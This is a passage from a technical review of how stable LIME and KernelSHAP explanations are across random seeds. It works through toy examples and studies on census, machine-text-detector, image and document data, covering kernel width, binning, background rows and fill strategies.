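Both runs rank the features in the same order, but debt counts three times as much as income in one run and only one and a half times as much in the other. The ranking can also change when the attributions barely do. If one run on the toy comment gives 0.41 to "stupid", 0.39 to "idiot" and 0.01 to "plan", and another swaps the first two values, no attribution has moved by more than 0.02 but the top word has changed.

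| Measure | Loan: same order, different sizes | Comment: similar sizes, top two swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index, top feature only | 1 | 0 |
| Spearman correlation | 1 | 0.5 |
| Kendall's $W$ | 1 | 0.75 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.71 | 0.997 |

Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, proposed two indices, both running from 0 to 100, that measure changes in the selected features separately from changes in their coefficients. The Variables Stability Index is the percentage of an explanation's features that two runs share, averaged over all pairs of runs. It ignores the order of the features and the size of their coefficients. Like the Jaccard index, it has a chance level above zero; random choices of seven features out of 20 would score 35 on average.

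To compute the Coefficients Stability Index, the analyst puts a 95% confidence interval around each coefficient, finds the share of pairs of runs whose intervals overlap for each feature, and averages these shares over the features. Visani and colleagues chose overlap because LIME's ridge penalty invalidates the usual test for equal coefficients. If the intervals are accurate, those from two runs overlap about 99.4% of the time whatever the sample size, because a small sample produces both more scatter and wider intervals. The index would be the same for the toy comment with 100 perturbations as with 10,000, although the standard error is ten times larger with 100. A low value shows that the coefficients vary more than their intervals imply, but a high value does not show that they are precise. Features that appear in only one run have no pair to compare, so the index leaves out the worst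 cases of unstable selection.

Visani and colleagues tried both indices on a model that predicts loan defaults from 20 variables in pooled data from Italian financial institutions. They explained the score of one reliable payer with ten LIME runs, each reporting seven variables. One choice of kernel width and ridge penalty gave consistent explanations and high indices, while another gave a different explanation on each run. Computing the indices took ten to twelve seconds on a laptop, so an analyst could check a single decision before relying on it.

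### Reruns on census data and the seed-noise floor

To show that a change affected an explanation, an analyst needs to know the seed-noise floor, which is how far the explanation moves when only the seed changes. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) measured this floor for LIME and KernelSHAP, then used it to judge the effect of sorting ages into bins, a common preprocessing step.

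Patel trained a random forest of 200 trees on UCI Adult, which contains records from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Patel then kept the forest fixed, and a check after the experiment confirmed that no split or leaf had changed. Patel explained its predictions for the same 120 people throughout, with 12 features each.

KernelSHAP ran with three seeds per person, using 1,500 sampled subsets and 40 background records. LIME ran with five seeds per person, using 5,000 perturbations. Patel turned off LIME's binning of numerical columns because it would have interfered with the experiment. Patel also turned off KernelSHAP's feature selection, which can set several attributions to exactly zero and create ties in the ranking. These settings depart from the software's defaults, so the results do not describe either package as an ordinary user would run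 it.

Between two runs on unchanged data, the median Spearman correlation was 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME. With 12 features, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.993, so a typical pair of KernelSHAP runs differed by at most one such swap. Swapping the fifth feature with the seventh and the ninth with the eleventh, for example, gives LIME's value of 0.944. The median overlap of the top three features was 100% for both methods.

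The size of LIME's attributions also varied more between runs than KernelSHAP's. Because the two methods use different units, Patel converted the attribution of age into a share of all the attributions for each person. The median difference in this share between two runs was 0.00439 for LIME and 0.00087 for KernelSHAP, about a fifth as large.

However, KernelSHAP evaluated the forest 60,000 times (1,500 subsets, each averaged over 40 background records), while LIME evaluated it 5,000 times. By the square-root law, giving LIME twelve times as many perturbations would cut its noise by a factor of about 3.5, removing most of the fivefold difference. These figures are therefore weak evidence about which method is more repeatable for the same number of evaluations.

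#### The effect of binning age

Patel next replaced each person's age with the midpoint of its bin before passing it to the forest. The bins either had equal widths or were quantile bins, which hold roughly equal numbers of people. With three equal-width bins, for example, every age below 41.3 became 29.2. The table gives the median change in the attribution for age as a multiple of the median change between two seeds.

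| Bins | KernelSHAP: change relative to floor | LIME: change relative to floor |
|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.23 |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.59 |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3, quantile | 17.0 | 1.15 |
| 5, quantile | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 10, quantile | 2.4 | 0.10 |

Binning moved KernelSHAP's attribution beyond its floor in all six conditions and LIME's in two. The count for LIME depends on the units, and falls to one when Patel expresses the attributions as shares.

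Ratios far below 1 are possible because Patel gave each person the same seed before and after binning, so LIME used identical perturbations in both runs and most of the sampling error cancelled out. The floor compares runs with different seeds, where the error does not cancel. A ratio of 0.06 therefore means that binning changes the attribution much less than rerunning LIME with a new seed does, not that binning has no effect. Someone who ran LIME once before and once after binning, with different seeds, would see mostly sampling noise.

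The same difference in seeds explains why LIME's rankings had a higher median correlation between binned and unbinned runs (at least 0.986) than between two runs on identical data (0.944). The higher correlation came from the perturbations, which the binned and unbinned runs shared, and not from binning making LIME more stable.

For KernelSHAP, the results on real data match the loan example. The median rank correlation never fell below 0.979, and the median overlap of the top three features was always complete. But using three equal-width bins typically shifted the attribution of age by about 5% of the total, which an analyst who checked only the ranking would have missed.

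Checking the predictions would not have revealed the change either. Binning altered the predicted class for 0.8% to 5.8% of the 120 people, and the forest separated high from low earners almost as well as before. For 45% to 94% of people, depending on the bins, the predicted class stayed the same but KernelSHAP's attribution of age shifted more than it did in 95% of reruns. LIME's fidelity did not reveal the change, as its median $R^2$, the share of the forest's local variation that the surrogate explains, stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 in every condition.

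#### What the forest received

The binning step changed the ages the forest received but not the forest's parameters. KernelSHAP mixes the person's values with those of a background record, and rounding the ages before or after this mixing gives the same result. Patel proved that explaining the forest with the binning step therefore gives exactly the same KernelSHAP attributions as explaining the original forest after rounding the ages of both the person and the background people. KernelSHAP's larger response is thus partly due to the changed input.

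This equivalence does not hold for LIME, which draws unrounded ages and fits a straight line through an output that now changes in steps. The line may smooth over the steps. LIME may also respond less because its intercept can absorb a change in the prediction. Shapley values must add up to the prediction minus the baseline, so the change has to appear in some attribution. Patel also suggests that LIME's noise may hide an effect as large as KernelSHAP's. This seems the weakest of the three reasons, because the shared seeds had already removed much of the noise, and KernelSHAP's change, as a share of all attributions, was still 3 to 14 times LIME's.

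Patel tested one feature of one dataset with one kind of model, and warns against applying the ratios to other settings. The method is easier to reuse. Anyone who claims that a change has altered an explanation can rerun the unchanged case with a few more seeds to measure how much the explanation varies from the seed alone.

### Reruns on detectors of machine-generated text

Agreement between runs is lowest for text. Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, explained the decisions of three detectors that try to tell ChatGPT's answers from human ones. They explained each of 305 documents, 50 to 150 words long, five times with LIME, Anchors and a variant of SHAP.

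Two of the detectors are fine-tuned versions of the language model RoBERTa. The study calls them Guo and Solaiman, after the researchers who built them, and they classified 99% and 92% of the documents correctly, respectively. The third, DetectGPT, needs no training on labelled examples. It judges a text by comparing it with randomly altered versions, so its output is also random. To save time, Schoenegger and colleagues cut the number of altered versions from 100 to five, and DetectGPT classified 74% of the documents correctly.

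| Explanation method | Guo detector | Solaiman detector | DetectGPT | Reported mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.179 | 0.204 | 0.023 | 0.136 |
| Anchors | 0.316 | 0.135 | 0.097 | 0.160 |
| SHAP (Partition Explainer) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.084 | 0.695 |

The values are Krippendorff's alpha across the five runs. Schoenegger and colleagues describe the means of 0.136 for LIME and 0.160 for Anchors as far below any reliable level. The three Anchors values average 0.183, not 0.160, but the difference is too small to change that judgement. Random attributions scored −0.167 in the same test, below the 0 expected from chance agreement, so −0.167 is a better baseline than 0 for these values. LIME was clearly better than random on the RoBERTa detectors, but still very noisy.

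The detector accounts for part of the low mean agreement. The Partition Explainer divides the text according to a fixed tree and draws no random perturbations, so it gives the same explanation on every run if the detector is deterministic. On DetectGPT, its alpha fell to 0.084 because the detector's output varied for the same text. This variation must also cause much of LIME's disagreement on DetectGPT. LIME's alphas on the RoBERTa detectors, which average 0.19, are the relevant measure of its own seed noise. The Partition Explainer's perfect scores do not indicate how reproducible KernelSHAP is, because KernelSHAP samples perturbations.

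In another test, Schoenegger and colleagues changed a passage in each document without changing the detector's decision, then compared the explanations of the unchanged words. For LIME, alpha was 0.478 on the Guo detector and 0.439 on Solaiman's, more than twice the values for reruns on identical documents. Editing a text should not make its explanations agree better. Shared random draws would produce this pattern, as they did in Patel's experiment, but whether they caused it here is only a guess.

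People who read a single explanation may not notice this variation. In a user study with 36 participants, those who saw LIME's explanations rated them more useful than the other groups rated theirs, but their accuracy in predicting the detectors' decisions fell from 74% before seeing the explanations to 64% afterwards. The study was not designed to show whether seed noise caused the drop. LIME also did no better than random attributions at picking a top word from the part of a mixed document that matched the detector's verdict.

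### Early results on images

LIME's explanations of images vary with the random seed. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, divided each of 1,735 ImageNet photographs into 50 superpixels and compared the heatmaps from one seed with those from four others. They used the structural similarity index, which measures how similar the local patterns of two images are and equals 1 if the images are identical. The average was 0.59 for the classifier GoogLeNet and 0.56 for ResNet-50.

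The same heatmaps appeared much more similar when Bansal and colleagues compared the directions of the edges in each pair and found a high correlation. They attribute this to the superpixels, whose outlines are the same in every run, so two heatmaps share many edges even if they highlight different parts of the photograph.

Averaging over many images also hid the problem. The researchers scored each heatmap by how accurately it located the main object. For GoogLeNet, the error for a single image had a standard deviation of 0.15 across seeds, compared with an average error of 0.33. The average over all images hardly changed with the seed, because increases in error for some images offset decreases for others. Changing the number of superpixels affected the dataset average of one of their accuracy scores 130 times as much as changing the seed did. A benchmark that reports only averages can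 therefore make LIME look reproducible even when its explanations of individual images are not.

### Why the results range from near agreement to near chance

| Study | Features per input | LIME perturbations | LIME's agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | 12 columns | 5,000 | Spearman 0.944 |
| Bansal and colleagues | 50 superpixels | Software default | Structural similarity 0.56 to 0.59 |
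| Schoenegger and colleagues, RoBERTa detectors | Words in texts of 50 to 150 words | 1,000 | Alpha 0.18 to 0.20 |

The number of features probably matters most. If a score depends on many features, each one accounts for a smaller part of it, but the sampling error of each attribution does not shrink in proportion. If the total and the residuals stay fixed, having ten times as many features makes the average attribution a tenth as large, so measuring it with the same relative precision takes a hundred times as many perturbations. Long texts have this problem because they contain many distinct words. When Visani and colleagues applied LIME to a version of their loan model with 100 variables, it gave many small attributions of nearly equal size, so they reduced the model to 20 variables before testing stability.

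Differences in sample size widened the contrast. Patel used 5,000 perturbations, or more than 400 per feature, while the detector study used 1,000, or about ten per word for a text of 100 distinct words. Under the approximate formula for alpha, increasing the number of perturbations from 1,000 to 16,000 would raise an alpha of 0.2 to about 0.8, because the seed variance would fall to a sixteenth. This calculation assumes that each run reports every word, but the LIME explanations in the study contained only ten words.

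As with the toy comment, such short lists magnify small errors, because a word left off the list gets a weight of zero. Patel kept all 12 features, so a near-tie could only change a feature's rank. The top three rarely changed, which suggests that their weights were well separated from the rest.

The classifier also matters, because seed noise comes from whatever the linear surrogate cannot fit. In the three studies, only the comparisons between detectors and between image networks changed the classifier alone, holding the data and the budget constant. LIME's agreement differed little between the two RoBERTa detectors, or between GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. It differed much more between studies, which suggests that those differences come from the inputs and settings rather than the particular network.

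The gap between the census and text results likely reflects a real difference in repeatability, although it is harder to say how much the measures themselves contribute. If the attributions and their errors are roughly bell-shaped and every feature is reported, Spearman's correlation and Krippendorff's alpha are almost equal, so switching from one to the other would not turn 0.944 into 0.2. Real attributions often consist of a few large values and many small ones, in which case alpha tends to be higher. The 0.56 for image heatmaps cannot be placed between these results because it measures structural similarity, which has no such correspondence with the other two measures.

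### A reliability index and its blind spot for seeds

Several researchers have looked for one number that would summarise how reliable an explanation is. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose the Explanation Reliability Index (ERI). An analyst makes a small change of some kind, measures how far the explanation moves on average and converts this drift, $\Delta$, into a score:

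$$\text{ERI}=\frac{1}{1+\Delta}.$$

A score of 1 means the explanation did not change. The index has separate versions for input noise, duplicated features, model updates, data shifts and transitions between consecutive time steps. The version for model updates covers the random seeds used to train the model, but no version isolates the effect of changing the explanation method's seed.

Seed noise therefore ends up in the other scores. Suppose an analyst adds noise $\delta$ to an input $x$ and explains both versions with LIME, using independent seeds $s$ and $s'$. If the distance is the squared difference between the lists of attributions, its average over seeds is

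$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert E_s(x)-E_{s'}(x+\delta)\rVert^2=\lVert\bar E(x)-\bar E(x+\delta)\rVert^2+V(x)+V(x+\delta).$$

Here $E_s(x)$ is the explanation with seed $s$, $\bar E(x)$ is its average over seeds and $V(x)$ is the total variance of the attributions. Only the first term on the right measures sensitivity to the input. When $\delta=0$, that term is zero but the drift is still $2V(x)$, which is the seed-noise floor in squared form. Sengupta and colleagues treat LIME's sampling noise as instability under small changes to the input, but this noise can change LIME's explanation even when the input stays the same.

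An ERI value also has no fixed meaning without the units of the attributions and a baseline. For example, if drift is the absolute change in attribution, Patel's median changes for age would give a score of 0.9997 for two KernelSHAP runs with different seeds and 0.979 for the change caused by three equal-width bins. Both scores look excellent, though the second change is 59 times the floor. If the same attributions were in percentage points instead of probabilities, the second score would drop to 0.32.

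The published benchmark offers only a limited test of the index on seed noise. Its main table covers brain recordings, human activity data and electricity demand, and has no results for LIME. SHAP appears as DeepSHAP, which works through the layers of a neural network instead of sampling subsets as KernelSHAP does. The table also includes an explainer that returns random numbers. For noise in the input, this explainer had a drift of 7.1 on the brain recordings, against 0.95 for SHAP, which correctly marks it as unreliable. For changes over time, however, its drift was 0.004 against SHAP's 0.012, and it was also lower than SHAP's on the other two datasets. Because the index ranks random numbers above a real explanation here, it cannot be separating noise from other change. One value in the table is also negative, which the definition of drift rules out.

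An explainer that always returns the same attributions gets a perfect score on the index. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend combining the index with a test of usefulness. In their comparison, the constant explainer scored 1 for stability over time, but its attributions had no predictive value. A gradient-based method scored 0.21 and was the most useful of those tested.

Older sensitivity measures also fail to separate sampling error from the effect of altering the input. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) benchmark LIME, KernelSHAP and Feature Ablation on 32 tabular datasets. They explain 20 slightly altered copies of each record and report the average and largest change in the attributions. Unless the analyst fixes the seed, the results for LIME and KernelSHAP include sampling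 error, while those for Feature Ablation do not, because it replaces features systematically rather than sampling at random. The largest of the 20 changes is especially likely to reflect an unlucky sample.

An analyst can correct for this by also rerunning the method on the unaltered input. If differences are measured as squared distances and the seed variance is similar for both versions of the input, subtracting the average difference between those reruns leaves approximately the part due to the alteration. Using the same seed for both versions, as Patel did, reduces the noise directly, but the analyst still needs reruns with different seeds to know whether someone else could see the effect in a single pair of explanations.

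## How the choice of perturbations changes the explanation

Different perturbation schemes usually have different limit explanations for the same decision, because they measure different things about the classifier. Two analysts who use different schemes can therefore report different numbers without either being wrong.

### One comment, four explanations

The toy classifier gives the comment a score of 0.9 with both insults, 0.7 with one and 0.1 with neither. An analyst who deletes words and weights all eight masks equally gets an attribution of 0.4 for "idiot". A second analyst also deletes words, but uses only the original comment and the three versions that each lack one word. Deleting "idiot" alone lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.7, so its attribution is 0.2. A third analyst uses a language model to fill each gap with a word that fits the comment. If the model always replaces an insult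 with an equally toxic one, every version scores 0.9 and the attribution of "idiot" is 0.

| Scheme | "stupid" | "idiot" | "plan" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete words, all masks weighted equally | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Delete at most one word | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Replace insults with equally toxic ones | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LIME's default scheme for text | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.07 |

The value 0.4 is the word's average effect over all combinations of the other words, including those that leave almost nothing of the comment. The value 0.2 is the effect of deleting only this word. A commenter who wants the comment restored needs the 0.2, because removing one insult leaves the score at 0.7, still above a removal threshold of 0.5. The 0 means that the classifier treats "idiot" the same as other insults that would fit in its place, not that the insult had no part in the removal.

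The last row shows the toy comment's attributions under the sampling rule and kernel that Mardaoui and Garreau describe. Here "plan" has an attribution of 0.07, although it never affects the score. When all masks count equally, the surrogate's errors cancel out for "plan". LIME weights the masks unequally, so the errors no longer cancel and part of the misfit ends up in the word's coefficient. A larger sample makes the estimate of 0.07 more precise but does not bring it closer to zero.

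These gaps are easy to distinguish from seed noise. With 100 perturbations, the 0.4 has a standard error of 0.02, and the 0.2 has a standard error of zero once the sample includes all four masks, because the surrogate fits them exactly.

Larger samples do not always help on real data either. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), LIME's error on the COMPAS and Adult datasets was no lower with 100,000 perturbations than with 500. On all four benchmarks, two other methods had a lower error with 100 perturbations than LIME had with 100,000. The paper attributes this to a constraint that the other methods' explanations satisfy and LIME's violate. Readers who don't need the constraint need not consider the explanation LIME converges to wrong, but more sampling does not change that explanation.

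### Kernel width

The attributions of 0.4 and 0.2 are the two ends of a range, and LIME's kernel width $\sigma$ can produce anything in between. With the weights that Tan and colleagues studied, LIME has the same limit explanation as a scheme that keeps each word with probability $q=1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$ and weights all perturbations equally. Deleting "idiot" costs 0.2 when "stupid" is present, which happens with probability $q$, and 0.6 when it is absent. The attribution of "idiot" is therefore

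$$0.2\,q+0.6\,(1-q)=0.6-0.4\,q .$$

This value is 0.20 at a width of 0.25, 0.31 at a width of 1, and 0.40 at a width of 5. Nothing about the comment or the classifier determines which width is right.

Widening the kernel to make explanations more repeatable also changes what they describe. Gruber found that a wider kernel made two runs on a wave-shaped function more alike, but the fitted line then described a much larger stretch of the function. *Regional Explanations*, another 2026 paper, adds that the width is especially hard to set when there are many features. In the ten-column linear model described earlier, one particular width made an influential column disappear from the explanation.

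### Bins and separately sampled columns in tables

By default, LIME divides numerical columns into quartile bins and gives an attribution to the bin a value falls in, not to the value itself. The sign of that attribution can depend on where the bin edges lie. Suppose income, in thousands, is the only column and runs from 0 to 80. A classifier approves every loan applicant with an income of at least 30 and refuses the rest, so it approves an applicant who earns 35. LIME picks one of four bins at random, then draws an income uniformly from that bin.

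| Bin edges | Applicant's bin | Approval rate inside the bin | Approval rate outside | Attribution of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60 | 20 to 40 | 50% | 67% | −0.17 |
| 30, 50, 65 | 30 to 50 | 100% | 67% | +0.33 |

With the first set of edges, the income that secured the loan appears to count against the applicant because half of the incomes in the same bin are too low. The software computes quartile edges from a reference table, so two analysts with different tables could get these two results from the same classifier and default setting.

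Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, criticise pairing bins with a linear surrogate because it loses the exact position of the classifier's decision boundary and lets someone manipulate the coefficients by altering the distribution of the sample. They propose fitting a decision tree instead, which places its own cuts where the classifier's output changes. *LIMEtree* (2020) also treats the choice of binning algorithm as arbitrary.

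Binning also adds seed noise. To query the classifier, the software has to draw a number from each bin, and in their fact sheet for LIME, Sokol and Flach identify this step as an extra source of randomness. They also point out that sampling bins across the whole table gives a neighbourhood that is closer to global than local, which the kernel then has to correct. In Gruber's tests on Boston house prices, binning gave less stable attributions at every sample size than drawing values from a normal distribution or from a smooth estimate of the column's distribution. Gruber still sees a practical case for bins, since a layperson can understand "income between 30 and 50" more easily than the slope of a regression line.

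If an analyst switches binning off, as Patel did, each coefficient becomes a slope per standard deviation of the column, which is in different units from a coefficient for a bin. Comparing coefficients from the two settings number by number would therefore be meaningless, even if both sets were free of noise.

Because LIME samples each column separately, it can also produce a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. Patel describes a worse case: when a table stores occupation as a set of yes-or-no columns, the software generates people with two occupations or none. Declaring occupation as a single categorical column prevents this, but LIME still draws the occupation without regard to age or education. According to *Regional Explanations*, ignoring such dependencies can make explanations inconsistent. Gruber agrees that unrealistic rows near the input could distort the fit, but encountered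 no such problem in practice and suggests that most models behave smoothly where data are sparse. The sample can also miss a rare category entirely, which leaves the regression with no information about it.

### Background data in KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP needs background data, but not bins or a kernel width. For a linear model, the Shapley value of a feature is its coefficient times the difference between the person's value and the background average. Suppose a loan score rises by 0.01 for every thousand of income, and an applicant earns 40 thousand. Income has an attribution of −0.10 if the background data covers all applicants, who earn 50 thousand on average, and +0.10 if it covers only refused applicants, who earn 30 thousand on average. The first attribution helps explain why the score is lower than a typical applicant's, and the second why it is higher than a typical refused applicant's.

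Whether a new set of background rows counts as a new seed or a new scheme depends on how the rows are chosen. If the procedure is to draw 100 training rows at random, the draw is part of the seed noise, and a larger background brings the result closer to the one for the full training set. If each analyst instead uses a fixed set of 100 rows as the reference, each set is a separate scheme with its own exact Shapley values, so evaluating every subset of features would not remove the disagreement between analysts.

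#### Retraining and background rows as separate sources

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) separately measured two sources of variation that are mixed together when a whole modelling project is rerun. In one set of runs, they retrained the model with new seeds and kept the explanation settings fixed. In the other, they kept the trained model fixed and drew 100 new background rows for each of five runs. They tested five kinds of model, from a single decision tree to the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data.

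On the two smaller datasets, with 392 and 988 records, retraining generally changed the explanations more than new background rows did. On the two larger ones, with about 45,000 records each, new background rows changed them more. These two kinds of variation call for different responses. Retraining produces a second classifier, and each explanation may be correct for its own classifier. When the classifier is fixed, the difference comes from how the analyst computed the explanation.

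The next table shows how often new background rows changed the feature with the largest attribution when the FT-Transformer stayed fixed.

| Data | People explained | Pairs of runs with different top features | People whose top feature changed in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9% | 67.7% |

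Hwang and colleagues warn that they could not fully separate the effect of the background from that of KernelSHAP's random sampling of feature subsets. For Give Me Some Credit, however, the budget of 1,024 subsets covers every combination of the ten features, so the background rows probably caused the changes in the last row. Increasing the number of background rows from 100 to 1,600 lowered the share of run pairs with different top-three features from 49% to 19%.

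The German Credit data, by contrast, have 16 features and therefore 65,536 subsets, far more than the budget. Even with the entire training set as the background, the neural networks' top three features differed in roughly 9% to 13% of run pairs under three of the four ways of choosing rows, because a larger background cannot remove the noise from sampling subsets.

The attributions changed little in these experiments. Measured by a distance based on their size, almost no pair of runs with 100 or more background rows differed by more than the study's random baseline. The changes in rank probably reflect near-ties, as in the toy comment. The paper's opening example is also unusually unstable. For one German Credit applicant with a predicted probability of bad credit of 0.94, two runs shared no top-three features, and no feature ranked in the top three in more than three of the five runs. The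 median applicant had three features that ranked in the top three in at least four runs.

#### A steadier background with a different limit

Hwang and colleagues found that KernelSHAP varied much less between runs when they summarised the training data by K-means cluster centres instead of drawing rows at random. But this changes the background, and so the Shapley values. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from those obtained with the full training set in 89% of comparisons when the background was cluster centres, and in 6% when it was 100 randomly drawn rows.

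Random rows therefore gave less repeatable explanations than cluster centres but, in this case, came closer to the full-data result. An analyst who judged the two backgrounds only by rerunning them would choose the cluster centres, even though random rows better approximated the full training set. The cluster centres may also describe people who could not exist. Patel avoided them because averaging numerical codes for occupations can give a fractional code, which the model's preprocessing turned into a person with no occupation.

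### Dividing an image into regions

For images, LIME needs a segmentation into regions, which it uses as features. Two analysts who segment an image differently get different features, so they cannot compute a rank correlation between their explanations without first converting both to a common unit such as pixels.

*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) tested nine ways of segmenting scanned invoices, budgets and forms into regions, which LIME then hid by painting them black. The image classifier was a ResNet-50. Some segmentations used Quickshift or SLIC, standard algorithms that group neighbouring pixels of similar colour. The others used the boxes that text-recognition software draws around text, a regular grid, or both.

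| Segmentation | Spearman correlation between runs | Surrogate's $R^2$ | Insertion score (higher is better) | Deletion score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
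| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

The insertion score measures how quickly the classifier's confidence rises as the regions of a black page are restored in order of importance. The deletion score measures how quickly confidence falls as the same regions of the full page turn black.

Telnoff and colleagues credit the better results to regions that match the structure of a document and to the smaller number of regions. The smaller number seems to explain more of the repeatability. A 4 × 4 grid cuts through words and tables, yet it had the highest correlation between runs. Adding finer grids to the text boxes steadily lowered the correlation, and the finest combinations did worse than SLIC. This fits the earlier account of seed noise, since more regions mean more coefficients to estimate from the same number of perturbations. All the segmentations became more consistent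 as the sample grew, but those with many regions needed far more perturbations.

The text boxes were slightly less repeatable than the grid but had the best insertion and deletion scores. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because these scores depend on the size of the regions and use the same black fill as the explanations. A separate test on identification codes gives more concrete evidence. Many documents in the collection carry a printed code that reveals their class, and earlier researchers had shown that classifiers exploit it.

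In 15 of 60 sampled documents, LIME with text boxes ranked the code as the most important region. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions in only five of those 15, and its average rank in the other ten was about 39. Telnoff and colleagues explain that SLIC merges the small code with the surrounding background, so no single region represents it. The test is somewhat one-sided because it covers only documents in which the text boxes had already found the code. Even so, an auditor using SLIC could have concluded that the classifier relied on page layout when it relied mostly on a serial number.

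### Filling the hidden regions

An image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so hiding a region means replacing its pixels with other values. In an example from Sokol and Flach, a network classified a photograph as an Eskimo dog with 83% probability. When they covered all the regions but one with each region's own average colour, the probability fell only to 77%, but when they used black instead, it fell to 9%.

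Filling regions with their average colours left enough of the dog's outline for the network to recognise it. The explanation then has to divide a drop of only six percentage points among nearly all the regions of the image, compared with 74 points when the fill is black. The problem gets worse with more regions, because small regions are often almost uniform in colour and averaging barely changes them. Black hides the content better, but using it assumes that the network doesn't react to black itself. The score for a class that often appears in dark photographs could rise, and grey carries the same risk for other classes. Blurring removes fine detail but keeps the rough colours, so it mainly tests whether the detail matters.

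Inpainting is meant to avoid such artificial patches by using a generative model to paint a plausible continuation of the surroundings. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) compares ordinary LIME with two inpainting versions. LIME-G, by Agarwal and Nguyen, uses an older model called DeepFill, while the paper's own version, LILI, uses a newer one called LaMa. In one photograph of a sticking plaster, LILI identified the plaster as the most important region, but none of eight simple colour fills did.

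Inpainting can also restore the object it is supposed to remove. When Lindl and colleagues masked three rose hips, a thin rim of red pixels remained outside the mask, and LaMa used it to paint the rose hips back in. The classifier's confidence stayed high, much as the toy classifier's score did when a language model replaced one insult with another. Extending the mask by eight pixels covered the rim, and LaMa then filled the area with background.

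#### Realism and repeatability

To measure realism, Lindl and colleagues computed the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the features a neural network extracts from real and altered images. Lower values mean the altered images are more like real ones. To measure repeatability, they explained each of 100 ImageNet photographs ten times and computed Kendall's $W$ for the ten most important regions. The last column below converts $W$ into the average rank correlation between pairs of runs.

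| Method | Fill | Distance from real images | Kendall's $W$ | Equivalent rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Average colour of the region | 30.5 | 0.889 | 0.88 |
| LILI | LaMa inpainting | 6.7 | 0.852 | 0.84 |
| LIME-G | DeepFill inpainting | 56.5 | 0.723 | 0.69 |

The most repeatable method did not use the most realistic images, but LIME-G was last on both measures, so there is no simple trade-off between repeatability and realism. LIME's lead over LILI is small compared with the variation between photographs. The standard deviation of $W$ across photographs was 0.08 with LIME and 0.11 with LILI.

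Lindl and colleagues suspect that inpainting is less stable because the content of a filled region depends on which other regions are hidden. This dependence creates interactions that a linear surrogate cannot represent. In the toy comment, suppose a language model replaces a missing insult with another insult if the other one is still visible, but uses neutral words when both are missing. The score is then 0.1 when both insults are missing and 0.9 otherwise. With all masks weighted equally, each insult still has an attribution of 0.4, the same as under deletion, but the surrogate's error on every mask rises from 0.1 to 0.2, so the standard error doubles.

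They suggest that larger masks may also be a cause. The stability test extended the masks by five pixels for both inpainting methods but not for LIME, so neighbouring regions overlapped. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the larger masks from that of inpainting itself.

LILI's best setting averaged −1.82, compared with −1.63 for LIME, on a test of whether the highlighted area is enough for the classifier to recognise the image (lower is better). The improvement is modest, since scores for the middle half of the photographs spanned more than a full point under either method. LILI also took about 12 seconds per explanation, while LIME took about four.

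### Removing words from text

Words can be deleted from a text without a fill to replace them, because most text classifiers accept inputs of any length. *LIMEtree* presents this as a major advantage of text over images, but deletion can change the meaning of the text. Deleting "not" from "this plan is not stupid" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, and deleting part of a prompt to a language model can change what the user is asking for. Deletion also puts words next to each other that were separate in the original. Sokol and Flach recommend grouping words that depend on each other, so that "not stupid" could be a single feature.

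An analyst can instead replace a word with a mask token, a placeholder that marks hidden words in the initial training of some language models. The other words then keep their positions. But if the later training on labelled comments never included the placeholder, the classifier may respond to it as arbitrarily as an image network responds to a black square.

Language model infilling gives fluent text, but the explanation then depends on which model fills the gaps. Suppose only "idiot" is missing from the toy comment, and the model replaces it with an equally toxic insult with probability $p$ and with a neutral word otherwise. The expected score is $0.9p+0.7(1-p)$, so the attribution of "idiot" is $0.2(1-p)$. This is 0.2 if the model never writes an insult and 0.02 if it writes one nine times out of ten. A language model trained to avoid offensive words would therefore make the insult look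 more important than an unfiltered model would. Auditors who use infilling need to name the model and its settings before anyone can compare their results.

Another choice is whether to remove all occurrences of a repeated word together, as LIME does, or separately. Suppose a comment contains "idiot" twice and scores 0.9 with both occurrences, 0.7 with one and 0.1 with none. As a single feature, "idiot" has an attribution of 0.8. If each occurrence is a separate feature and all masks count equally, each has an attribution of 0.4, and another word with 0.5 would move from second place to first. Treating all occurrences as one feature also hides differences in meaning. In "kill the lights or I'll kill you", only the second "kill" is a threat, but the explanation gives a single attribution for both.

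### The dispute over unrealistic inputs

Many perturbations are inputs that nobody would ever submit. Researchers disagree about whether a classifier's behaviour on them belongs in an explanation. The dispute is sharpest for Shapley values, where it comes down to two definitions of $v(S)$, the value of knowing only the features in $S$:

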